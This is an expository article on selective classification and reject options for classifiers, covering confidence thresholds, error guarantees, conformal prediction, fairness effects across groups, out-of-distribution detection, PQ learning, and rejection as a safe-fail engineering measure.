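| Network | Errors with no rejects | Rejects needed for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
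| Two layers, with hand-designed features | about 6% | 14% |
| Fully connected, reading raw images | 8.1% | 19.4% |
| First convolutional network | 5.0% | 12.1% |
| Second convolutional network | 4.6% | 9% |

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image. The two middle rows come from *Backpropagation applied to handwritten zip code*, another 1989 paper by the group. The first row gives results on a different set of test digits from the other rows.

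These reject rates are somewhat optimistic, because the group chose the thresholds on the same test digits it used to measure the errors. However, LeCun and colleagues attributed about a quarter of the second network's errors, or about 1.1% of the handwritten test set, to wrong labels. These may have raised the reject rate by forcing the network to reject some digits it had read correctly in order to reach 1% error. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a later comparison of digit readers by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, still gave reject rates where they were available.

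In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv wrote that selective classification had "not yet been considered" for deep neural networks, though they cited two papers, from 1995 and 2000, on rejection in earlier neural networks. LeCun's second network had four hidden layers, so whether the claim is true depends on what counts as deep. Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced a way to choose the threshold with a guarantee on the error rate for new images.

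### Three confidence scores

The simplest confidence score is the softmax response, the network's largest class probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared it with a score based on dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units, usually only during training. For this score, the network also processes each new image several times with different units switched off. If the output for the top class varies a lot between runs, confidence is low.

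An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting points. The networks tend to disagree on difficult inputs, which lowers the averaged confidence. Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one, so Rabanser proposed comparing the predictions of a single network at different stages of its training.

The softmax response and repeated dropout gave nearly identical risk-coverage curves on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The softmax response was clearly better on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At 60% coverage, its error rate was 10%, compared with more than 20% for dropout.

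A threshold on the softmax response can work even though, as critics object, the values are not true probabilities. Correct predictions only need to tend to score higher than wrong ones, which is possible even when a model is overconfident. Geifman and El-Yaniv had no rigorous explanation for why the softmax response ranks images well, but they found that when a small network correctly labeled a digit as an 8, the units typical of an 8 responded much more strongly than when it used that label wrongly.

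### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A designer who tries many thresholds on a set of images and keeps the best may simply have been lucky with those images. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected for this. Their procedure takes a finished network, a target error rate, a permitted failure probability δ and a set of labeled images that the network has not trained on. It then works as follows:

1. Sort the images by confidence and set the threshold at the middle one.
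2. Count the accepted images, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true selective risk.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more images. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time.

With 5,000 images the search takes 13 steps. The bound b in step 3 is the solution of

Σ (from j = 0 to k) of C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / (number of steps)

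The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate were b. Dividing δ by the number of steps accounts for each threshold being another chance to see few errors by luck. Even with no errors in 1,000 accepted images, the bound at δ = 0.001 is about 0.9%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv let the user specify a target risk because a rejection cost is hard to set for, say, an autopilot that can disengage itself. They tested the procedure with δ = 0.001, using half of each dataset's held-out images to set the threshold and the other half to check it:

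| Dataset and network | Target error | Test error | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 1.87% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10% | 9.38% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.64% | 25.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10% | 9.88% | 65.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, five guesses | 2% | 1.89% | 59.4% |

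In the last row, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five. The paper's best-known claim is that its method guarantees 2% error on this task with 99.9% probability, at almost 60% coverage.

The paper's printed bounds are lower than the ones its formula gives. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the network accepted about 3,900 of the 5,000 images used to set the threshold and got about 31 of them wrong. For those counts, the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, but the paper reports 0.99%. For the 2% target in the last row, the formula gives about 2.3%. The method is sound, and every test error rate stayed below its target, but guaranteeing those targets with 99.9% probability would have required lower coverage.

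The guarantee also holds only for new images from the same source as the labeled ones, and it covers only the average error rate over all accepted images.

### Guarantees for sets of labels

Conformal prediction guarantees that a set of labels will usually contain the correct one. Suppose a designer has 99 labeled cases for calibration and records the probability the network gives to each case's correct label, and the tenth lowest is 0.15. For a new case, the prediction set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

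The method assumes that the new case and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The probability assigned to the new case's correct label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It falls among the lowest ten at most 10% of the time, so the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. For the carelessly closed 9, with posteriors of 0.6 and 0.4, the set is {9, 4}. A system can abstain unless the set has exactly one label.

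Papers on conformal prediction use "coverage" to mean the chance that a prediction set contains the correct label, not the share of cases a model answers.

The 90% is an average over all the calibration samples the designer might have drawn. With any one sample of 99 cases, the long-run rate is typically within about three percentage points of 90%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee applies to the threshold actually chosen, whose error rate is below the bound with high probability.

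Conformal risk control extends the average guarantee to other losses, as long as they have a maximum and cannot increase as the set grows. One example is the share of a tumor's pixels that an outline on a scan misses. The designer chooses the tightest outline for which

(total loss on the n calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss on one case and α is the target. With 999 cases, B = 1 and a target of 10%, the calibration losses may add up to at most 99. An earlier method, risk-controlling prediction sets, provides a high-probability guarantee for the chosen setting instead. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, point out that both methods limit the expected loss over all cases. Neither limits the loss among the cases a model chooses to answer.

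### How selecting cases breaks the guarantee

Suppose the hundred cases from the earlier example belong to a two-class problem, and a hospital wants sets that contain the right label 90% of the time. The model's best single answer is right on 90.9% of cases, so one label per case is enough. But if doctors look at the sets only for the 15 hard cases, those sets contain the right label only 60% of the time. The guarantee still holds because it applies to the average over all cases.

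*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) attributes the failure to a loss of exchangeability. A case selected for being hard is not comparable with a calibration sample that is mostly easy. The paper instead calibrates only on a reference set, the calibration cases that would also have been selected if they had been in the new case's place. In the hospital, these are the hard calibration cases. The model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.4 in 40% of them, so the cut-off must fall to 0.4 to reach 90% coverage. Every hard case then gets a set with both labels, which amounts to abstaining.

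The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the repaired guarantee holds for any symmetric selection rule, one that does not depend on the order of the cases. The reference set is easy to find when the rule uses only the inputs, as with a fixed confidence threshold. If the rule also uses the labels, the program may have to compute a separate reference set for each label the new case could have. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses the same symmetry condition to control other losses among the selected cases.

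Symmetry often fails when cases arrive one at a time. For example, a clinic might stop referring patients once the day's places are full, so selection depends on who arrived first. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) handles such rules with permutation tests, which compare the actual order of the data with other possible orders. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) found that, in a simulation with a target error rate of 40%, all but one existing method of choosing calibration cases missed the target.

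Reference sets can also become too small. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine reference cases. With fewer, the prediction set must include every label to be valid.

Choosing among several prediction sets for the same case causes a similar problem. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) restores the guarantee by making the choice depend only weakly on the particular sets, with the parameters η and τ limiting that dependence. The original sets then need higher coverage, 1 − (α − τ)e^(−η). With α = 0.1, τ = 0.01 and η = 0.5, they need about 94.5% coverage for the chosen set to have 90%.

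### Certifying risk and coverage together

A system can easily meet a cap on selective risk by answering almost nothing, so Yu and Liu give a single certificate guaranteeing, with a chosen probability, that selective risk is below a cap, coverage is above a floor, and the system's utility is above a calculated value. Utility is the value of the answers given minus the penalty for abstentions.

The selective risk is the hardest of the three to bound because it is a ratio, and both its parts vary from sample to sample. Yu and Liu use a quantity that avoids the division. For a cap of α, each case scores

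- 0 if the model abstains
- −α if it answers correctly
- 1 − α if it answers wrongly

The average score is zero or less exactly when the selective risk is at most α. If the system withholds the 15 hard cases out of the hundred and the cap α is 5%, the scores add up to 3.1 − 85 × 0.05 = −1.15, so the system meets the cap.

At low coverage, the scores have low variance because most of them are zero. A bound that uses this variance is tighter than one based only on the range of possible scores. As the coverage floor π falls, the safety margin grows as 1/√π instead of 1/π. At a floor of 4%, these factors are 5 and 25.

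The procedure tests a grid of settings, fixed in advance, on separate data and returns the setting with the best guaranteed utility. If no setting passes, it reports that the task is infeasible. On COCO, a dataset for labeling every pixel of a photograph, the method certified coverage 22 percentage points higher than a standard version of conformal risk control did, but the standard version was better on ADE20K, another such dataset. Yu and Liu do not claim that the certificate holds when new data come from a different source.

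### How far real rankings fall short

A guarantee limits the risk at a threshold, but the ranking determines how many cases the model can answer at that risk. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real rankings with a perfect one that puts every correct answer ahead of every error. If a model's accuracy without abstention is a, a perfect ranking gives the following accuracy at coverage c:

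1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

In the hundred cases, a is 0.909, so a perfect ranking would make no errors at 85% coverage. Actual accuracy at that coverage is about 96.4%, which leaves a gap of 3.6 percentage points. If the posteriors are exact, better scores cannot close this gap, because nothing in the inputs distinguishes the 2.5 expected errors among the 25 middling cases from the correct answers. Geist and Wilkinson compared digit readers with the same ideal in 1992, and part of the inefficiency they found may have had this cause.

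Besides noise of this kind, Rabanser and Papernot list four causes of the gap. The model may be too simple for the task, its scores may rank cases in the wrong order, the evaluation sample may be small, or training may have stopped short of the best solution or used data unlike the new cases. Their theorem adds up these contributions to give an upper limit on the gap. They acknowledge that the causes interact, so the theorem does not show exactly how much of a particular gap each one explains.

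The experiments varied each cause separately. On CIFAR-100, larger networks came closer to the perfect ranking than a small one. The ranking was worse on CIFAR images that human labelers disagreed about. The gap from the perfect ranking also grew with more severe corruption of CIFAR-10 images, and when a network for detecting cancer in tissue images was tested on data from a different hospital.

Temperature scaling made the probabilities better calibrated but left the gap on CIFAR-100 almost unchanged. With more than two classes, it can change how some inputs rank by confidence. Suppose image A has a confidence of 0.881 and one plausible rival to its top class, while image B has a confidence of 0.892 and two equally plausible rivals. Dividing the raw outputs by 2 lowers the confidences to 0.731 and 0.670, so A now ranks above B. In practice the effect is small. Histogram binning, another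 calibration method, can make the ranking worse because it gives the same score to all inputs whose confidence falls within a given range.

Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging changes how the inputs are ranked. Rabanser and Papernot also suggest testing whether a ranking can improve by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. If it predicts them better than the first model's confidence does, the ranking leaves out useful information.

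### When a higher threshold hurts a group

A ranking can work well on average and still fail for some people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to rely on the presence of a tube or another support device. It then tends to miss patients who have the fluid but no device, and these are the patients who may still need a diagnosis.

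Jones and colleagues divided each dataset into groups by correct label and cue, such as patients with fluid and no device. The networks did not receive this information. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the networks abstained more, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy did not always benefit:

- On MultiNLI, where a network judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell to 50%. In the second-worst group it rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.
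- On the X-rays, on photographs of birds and on online comments, accuracy in the worst group rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On CelebA, where a network identifies hair color in photographs of celebrities, the worst group started below 50%, and its accuracy fell as the network abstained more.

Repeated dropout gave similar results to the softmax response. Jones and colleagues chose their datasets because earlier work had found misleading cues in them, so the results do not show how common the problem is elsewhere.

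To explain the pattern, they give each case a margin, which is the confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A threshold τ removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ. The accuracy on the rest depends on how many cases remain on each side. If F(τ) is the share of cases with a margin of at most τ, then

accuracy = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

Suppose the margins in each of three groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1:

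| Average margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy at τ = 1 | Coverage at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 95.6% | 52.3% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% | 33.2% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% | 33.2% |

In the last group, the model is wrong more often than right, and its most confident answers are the least accurate. A higher threshold removes the less confident answers and leaves mostly confident errors. If this group makes up 10% of the population and the first group the other 90%, raising the threshold increases overall accuracy from 79.7% to 91.4%, which hides the decline in the last group.

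Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric curves that includes the bell curve, accuracy always rises with the threshold if accuracy starts at 50% or more, and always falls otherwise. They extended part of this result to lopsided curves. The extension does not cover the X-ray and bird data, where the worst group's accuracy started above 50% but the group had a long tail of confident errors.

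Even a group whose accuracy rises may gain less than it would from a neutral rejector. To simulate one, Jones and colleagues kept the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them across the groups at random. In the mixed population above, this would give the smaller group an accuracy of about 64%, versus 31.8% under the real threshold. In all five datasets, the worst groups did substantially worse than under this random reference.

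Matching the reference is hard when the groups' error rates differ widely before any cases are rejected. Suppose the error rate is 20% in the worst group and 5% in the others. When the threshold first rises above zero, the model must reject cases in the worst group at least four times as often as in the others. In practice, models made too many confident errors in the worst groups to reject cases there at the required rate.

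Jones and colleagues tested a remedy that changes the predictor instead of the threshold. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all cases, while group distributionally robust optimization minimizes the highest average loss of any group. Without abstention, networks trained this way had much more similar accuracies across groups. Raising the threshold then consistently improved accuracy on the worst group, at close to the rate of the random reference, although small gaps remained on the X-ray and bird data. The method needs group labels during training, which designers often don't have.

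*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* distinguishes average guarantees from conditional ones, which hold within specified subgroups. A designer can obtain a conditional guarantee by calibrating separately on each group's cases, but this requires knowing which group a new case belongs to.

Jones and colleagues left open whether it is fair for a model to answer far fewer cases from some groups than from others. Such differences can also be deliberate. Rabanser showed that a model's owner can train it to report falsely low confidence on chosen inputs while its accuracy stays high, and so deny service to some people under the pretext of caution. Checking calibration can reveal this, even though calibration does little to improve how a model ranks cases by confidence. If a model is right on 95% of a group's cases but reports a confidence of 60%, an auditor with labeled cases from that group can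 detect the mismatch. Rabanser combines such an audit with a cryptographic proof that the owner ran the audit on the model in use.

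## Rejecting inputs unlike the training data

The guarantees for thresholds and conformal sets do not extend to inputs from a new source. A classifier can still assign a very high posterior probability to such an input, for example when a digit reader is given the letter B.

Suppose a machine sorts bolts by length. Half are short, averaging 40 mm, and half are long, averaging 44 mm. The lengths of each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The loss is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection, so Chow's rule answers when the larger posterior is at least 0.8. Then a 60 mm drill bit falls onto the belt. Almost no bolt is that long, but the length is about 66 million times as probable for a long bolt as for a short one. The posterior for "long" is therefore 0.99999998, so the machine sorts the drill bit as a long bolt.

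| Length | Larger posterior | Density per mm | Chow's rule | Density threshold of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 mm | 0.5 | 0.12 | rejects | accepts |
| 44 mm | 0.88 | 0.11 | answers | accepts |
| 48 mm | 0.998 | 0.014 | answers | accepts |
| 60 mm | 0.99999998 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | answers | rejects |

The density measures how common a length is among all bolts. A threshold of 0.001 rejects anything shorter than about 34 mm or longer than about 50 mm, including roughly one bolt in 800. It does not reject a 44 mm nail, because 44 mm is the most common length for a long bolt. To reject the nail, the machine would need another measurement, such as weight.

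### Distance rejection

Dubuisson and Masson added a density threshold to Chow's rule in 1993, for problems such as diagnosing faults in machines. Engineers can usually record normal operation and a few known faults, but a machine may later fail in a way that nobody has recorded. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, credit Dubuisson and Masson with first setting a threshold on the mixture density, which weights the density of each class by how common the class is:

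f(x) = sum over all classes i of P(class i) × f(x | class i)

The system rejects x as unknown if f(x) is below a limit, and applies Chow's rule to the rest. Le Capitaine and Frélicot also describe labels based on distance, such as α/(α + d²). Unlike posteriors, these labels don't have to add up to one. With α = 1 and d measured in standard deviations, the drill bit scores 0.015 for "long" and 0.010 for "short", so it fits neither class.

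*On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition* (Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier, 1999) applied both thresholds to detecting worn-out converters, which the law required cars to do. Ageing a converter takes a long run on an engine bench, so the study used data from only two converters, one fresh and one worn to the emission limit. The program assigned a converter to one of these two classes only if the posterior for that class exceeded 0.7 and the density was at least 0.02.

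Ordinary distance-based rejection does not distinguish a half-worn converter, which is still legal, from one worn far past the limit. Boatas and colleagues therefore defined a region on each side of the worn converter's data, labeling one for unknown but presumably good converters and the other for the worst. They had not yet measured how often the program would raise false alarms on the road.

### What modern detectors compute

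Research on neural networks calls this problem out-of-distribution detection. One family of detectors still estimates the density of the input itself. Ruggieri and Pugnana list mixtures of bell curves and two kinds of neural network, normalizing flows and variational autoencoders, as ways to do this. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which such networks gave images unlike the training data a higher density than images like it.

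An input can have high density and still be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, although a typical sequence has about 600 heads. A detector that rejects inputs below a density threshold would accept the all-heads sequence if it accepted any.

Feature-distance detectors use a classifier's features, the numbers in its last hidden layer. The Mahalanobis method averages these features for each class and measures how far a new input is from the nearest average, allowing for how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. It fails when the classifier has not learned features that distinguish the foreign input. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats because its training never required it to tell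 them apart. The method ranked a random familiar image as more familiar than a random dog 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Irrelevant features can obscure useful ones. On networks trained on ImageNet, Li, Lu and colleagues raised the same measure by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful combinations of features. But they needed foreign images to choose these combinations, and the best choice for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others.

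Output-based detectors use the classifier's raw outputs, one number per class. The softmax response depends only on the differences between these numbers, while the energy score also depends on their size. Raw outputs of 10 and 8 give the same softmax response as 3 and 1, which is 0.88. The energy score, calculated here as the logarithm of the sum of the outputs' exponentials, is 10.1 for the first pair and 3.1 for the second, so a threshold on it can reject the second pair and keep the first. Neither score helps if a foreign input produces a strong response for one class, as could happen if an airplane has the features a network uses to tell cats from dogs. In tests on toxic and harmless text mixed with foreign text, *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) found that rejecting by energy hardly reduced the risk.

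Li, Lu and colleagues conclude that a classifier trained only on familiar classes is unsuited to detecting unfamiliar inputs, and that ensembles, larger models and an added "unseen" class do not fix this. They object that output-based scores flag ambiguous familiar inputs as unfamiliar. This matters less for a reject rule, which should often reject both kinds of input. They also object that unfamiliar inputs can receive confident answers, and this objection applies fully to a reject rule.

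### Rejecting errors and foreign inputs together

A deployed system has to reject inputs it is likely to get wrong as well as inputs unlike its training data. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found four separate fields working on failure detection, each with its own metrics and baselines. It also criticizes tests in which every unusual input belongs to a class the model wasn't trained on. A blurred photograph of a cat is also unusual, but the model may still label it correctly, in which case rejecting it would withhold a correct answer.

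Some researchers combine the two tasks in a single score. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) traces this approach to Xia and Bouganis in 2022 and Narasimhan and colleagues in 2024. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each task its own score and threshold. The system returns a prediction only if the novelty score and the softmax response both pass their thresholds.

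They compared the two approaches on the OpenOOD benchmark, which mixes familiar test images with foreign ones. The table below gives the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, counting every accepted foreign image as an error. The foreign images are "far" ones, which look very different from the training data, such as handwritten digits for a network trained on photographs.

| Novelty score | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, with softmax | ImageNet, alone | ImageNet, with softmax |
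|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 36.8% | 36.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Energy | 34.6% | 34.2% | 21.4% | 9.8% |
| Nearest neighbors in feature space | 34.7% | 33.5% | 10.3% | 7.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 46.5% | 35.5% | 9.9% | 7.7% |
| Gram (correlations between features) | 54.9% | 31.3% | 42.5% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-100, Gram was the worst score in the table when used alone but the best one to combine with the softmax response. Although it ranks the network's own errors badly, it detects images unlike the training data that the softmax response misses. Energy did better than the softmax response on CIFAR-100 but had more than twice its risk on ImageNet.

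Training methods can involve the same conflict. CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another, made a CIFAR-100 network better at recognizing handwritten digits as unlike its training data but worse at ranking its own errors.

The second threshold helped much less with "near" foreign images, which resemble the training data. On CIFAR-100, the best pair of scores lowered the average risk only from 20.2% to 19.6%. Training the network with SURE+, a recipe Li, Sha and colleagues assembled from existing techniques, lowered it more, to 17.3% with the softmax response alone.

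These comparisons favor two thresholds because, at each level of coverage, the measure uses the pair that works best on the test images. Adding a score can therefore never make the result worse. In a more realistic trial, Li, Sha and colleagues set the thresholds with one foreign dataset, CIFAR-10, and tested them with another, the digits of MNIST. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of familiar images answered correctly. It was 24.4 with a softmax threshold and 26.0 with two thresholds. Two thresholds set on the digits themselves would have scored 31.9. Not knowing which foreign images to expect therefore lowered F1 by 5.9 points, more than the 1.6 points gained by adding the second threshold.

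### Using the test inputs themselves

A learner needs no assumptions about unfamiliar inputs if it receives a batch of them, unlabeled, before it has to answer. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) formalizes a version of this problem as PQ learning. The learner gets labeled examples from a source P and unlabeled test inputs from a source Q, which may have nothing in common with P. It must guarantee that it wrongly answers only a small share of inputs from Q and rejects only a small share of inputs from P.

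No learner can be guaranteed to reject few inputs from the test distribution Q, since all of them might be unlike the training distribution P. But the rejection rate on Q is at most the rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If a tenth of the test inputs are foreign and the rest come from P, a learner that rejects 2% of inputs from P rejects at most 12% of inputs from Q.

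Suppose the correct answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval on a line and "no" outside it, and all 1,000 training examples are "no". The interval could lie in any gap between neighboring examples, so a learner that answers only when all rules consistent with the training data agree would reject nearly every new input. Goldwasser and colleagues' learner instead rejects a gap only if it contains more than k test inputs, and answers "no" elsewhere. The interval fits inside one gap, so the learner makes at most k errors. If 1,000 test inputs come from the same source as the training examples, only about one gap in 2,000 contains more than ten of them. Setting k = 10 therefore rejects almost nothing and keeps errors to at most 1%. If an adversary puts 500 copies of one input in a gap, the learner rejects that gap.

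Their general algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Among the classifiers that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer the remaining inputs with h.

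The correct rule is always among the candidates in step 2, and it disagrees with h wherever h is wrong. The algorithm therefore cannot stop while h is wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs it still answers. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The rejected region contains no training examples, and because it is built in so few rounds, it is unlikely to contain many other inputs from P. Step 2 needs only ordinary training on an artificial dataset, in which the training examples appear many times with h's labels and the remaining test inputs appear once with the opposite labels.

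Both guarantees hold even against an adversary who knows h and the algorithm, because the learner decides what to reject after the adversary has chosen the test inputs. But they require a lot of data. For intervals, with 10,000 labeled and 10,000 unlabeled examples and 95% confidence, the upper bounds are 13% for rejections on P and 26% for errors on Q. With a million of each, they fall to 1.5% and 3.1%. The error rate is also a share of all test inputs, including those rejected, so if the learner rejects 90% of them, an error rate of 3% means 30% of its answers are wrong.

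The correct rule must belong to a known class and stay the same for P and Q, and the training labels must be correct. If the best rule in the class is wrong on 1% of cases from each source, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below about 3.5%. Finding the classifier with the fewest errors can also take impractically long, even for simple classes.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simpler version on handwritten letters. It trains one classifier to identify lowercase letters and another to distinguish training images from test images, then rejects images that look too much like test images. In one test, half the images were near-copies of a few letters that the first classifier had misidentified. SelectiveNet rejected 24% of the images in this test, hardly more than the 21% of ordinary letters it rejected, and it misidentified the copies. SelectiveNet did much better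 when capital letters replaced the near-copies, with an error rate of 0.8%. The simpler version had low error and rejected few ordinary letters in both tests, although the theorem does not cover it.

Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using rejection as a substitute for representative data. A face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people might reject dark-skinned people far more often, and these rejections can also harm them.

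### Cheaper and tighter versions

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) reduced the computation that PQ learning requires. Its algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first separates the inputs that the classifier labels "yes" from those it labels "no". Within each group, it repeatedly trains another classifier to flag test inputs but very few training inputs, and rejects whatever that classifier flags.

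The separation is necessary because simple classifiers may be unable to tell the two sources apart without it. Suppose the classifiers are straight lines through the origin, the training data are two opposite points, u and −u, and the foreign inputs are another such pair, v and −v. Any line through the origin that misses these points has u and −u on opposite sides, so no line can put both of them on one side and v and −v on the other. After the separation, each group has one point from each pair, and a line can tell those two points apart.

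This task is easier than finding the classifier with the fewest errors, and Kalai and Kanade proved that no easier task is enough for PQ learning. The task can still be hard, because an efficient method for rules that join conditions with "and" would also solve a learning problem that Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, describe as long open and widely believed to be intractable.

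In another paper from the same year, Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, went back to Chow's fixed cost for each abstention, here α. Their algorithm considers every classifier that fits the training data and chooses the abstentions that minimize the total loss under the worst of them. For a class with VC dimension d, a measure of its complexity that equals 2 for intervals, the expected loss per test input is at most

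α × (total variation distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n) / n

With intervals, 10,000 examples of each kind, α = 0.2 and a distance of 0.1, the bound is 0.026. Abstaining on the tenth of test inputs that are foreign to P accounts for 0.02 of that. The last term shrinks roughly as 1/n, while the bounds in PQ learning shrink as 1/√n, which Goldwasser and colleagues had proved is the fastest rate possible in general. Kalai and Kanade get the faster rate by minimizing the loss on the test inputs directly, without a separate limit on rejections from P. Their bound holds on average over possible samples, so a particular run can do worse.

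Later work obtained efficient algorithms by assuming that the learner knows the distribution of the training inputs, starting with *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel et al., 2024). The 2026 method of Chandrasekaran and colleagues also separates the inputs the classifier labels "yes" from those it labels "no". It looks for a polynomial whose average is much larger over the test inputs in one group than over the training inputs, and rejects the inputs where the polynomial is largest. Each round of rejection removes a larger share of the test inputs than of the training inputs. The proofs cover training inputs such as random bit strings or points from a bell curve, but photographs follow no such known distribution.

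## How rejection came to be defended as a safety measure

Papers on unfamiliar inputs usually justify rejection by the harm a wrong answer could do. The early designers mainly wanted to save clerks' wages, and no researcher systematically compared the reject option with fuses and safety valves until 2016.

### Stated reasons from 1957 to 2025

The abstract of Chow's 1957 paper mentions a function that measures "the consequences of system decisions". For the system in that paper, a bad consequence was a misread check. By 1970, Chow was describing a machine's performance by its tradeoff between errors and rejects.

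Researchers in the 1990s often promised that rejection would improve results on the remaining cases. Hendrickx and colleagues cite a 1992 paper by Pudil and colleagues for this benefit, and Geifman and El-Yaniv cite a 1995 paper on neural networks with "improving classification reliability" in its title. Diagnosis gave researchers a more serious reason to use rejection. Dubuisson and Masson had machine faults in mind in 1993, and Bartlett and Wegkamp discussed medical tests in 2008.

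In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv wrote that their guaranteed error rates could allow deep networks to be used in "mission-critical applications". Franc and colleagues begin their paper on optimal rejection by citing the losses that errors can cause in safety-critical applications. In *Confidential Guardian* (2025), Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues call cautious predictions "crucial for limiting harmful errors in safety-critical applications".

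The older reasons for rejection remained in use. Hendrickx and colleagues list three benefits of abstaining: better performance on the cases a model answers, more trust from users, and time saved because people handle only a few cases. They cite a source only for the first benefit.

Some authors appeal instead to how people judge experts. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, quotes a 2004 paper by Ferri and Hernández-Orallo, who observe that people call an expert wise for staying silent and asking others instead of making a mistake. A classifier with a reject option only stays silent, however, so somebody else has to arrange the second opinion. Schuster also cites Campagner and colleagues, who in 2019 valued abstention because it shows a human decision-maker which cases need more information.

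### Fuses, valves and the reject option

Engineers had long used devices that make a failure less dangerous. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) described four strategies common to many fields. Designers can remove a hazard, for instance by using fireproof materials. They can add reserves, for instance by building a bridge to carry twice its expected load. They can make a device shut itself down when something goes wrong. Hansson's examples include the safety valve on a steam boiler and the dead man's handle, which stops a train if the driver falls asleep. Designers can also place several independent barriers in a row. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorted 24 principles from the safety literature into four categories, including one called "safe fail".

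Hansson argues that these strategies do more than reduce known probabilities. Hansson would fit lifeboats to a ship even if its builder had a convincing plan for making it unsinkable and an analysis showed that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved, because the analysis may be wrong. Decision theorists call a situation "risk" when the probabilities are known and "uncertainty" when they are not. Chow's rule deals with risk, since it takes the posterior probabilities as given, but an input unlike anything in the training data is a case of uncertainty.

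*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applied the four categories to machine learning. It defines safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events, and counts an event as harmful only if its severity exceeds some threshold. By this standard, a wrong diagnosis or prison sentence can be a safety problem, but a poorly chosen news story on a web portal or a misread oil-company invoice is not.

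Varshney treats the reject option as the counterpart of safe fail. The model abstains when its prediction appears unreliable, and a human operator typically examines the case and makes the prediction instead. Varshney warns against relying on the usual trigger for rejection, which is closeness to the boundary between classes. Where there are few or no training examples, the boundary's position depends largely on the model's assumptions, so a large distance from it is little evidence that a prediction is reliable. Varshney recommends always asking a person when the combination of features is rare.

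*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes a project to predict which IBM employees would resign. The project used manual inspection for rare cases, such as an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion and resembled nobody else in the data.

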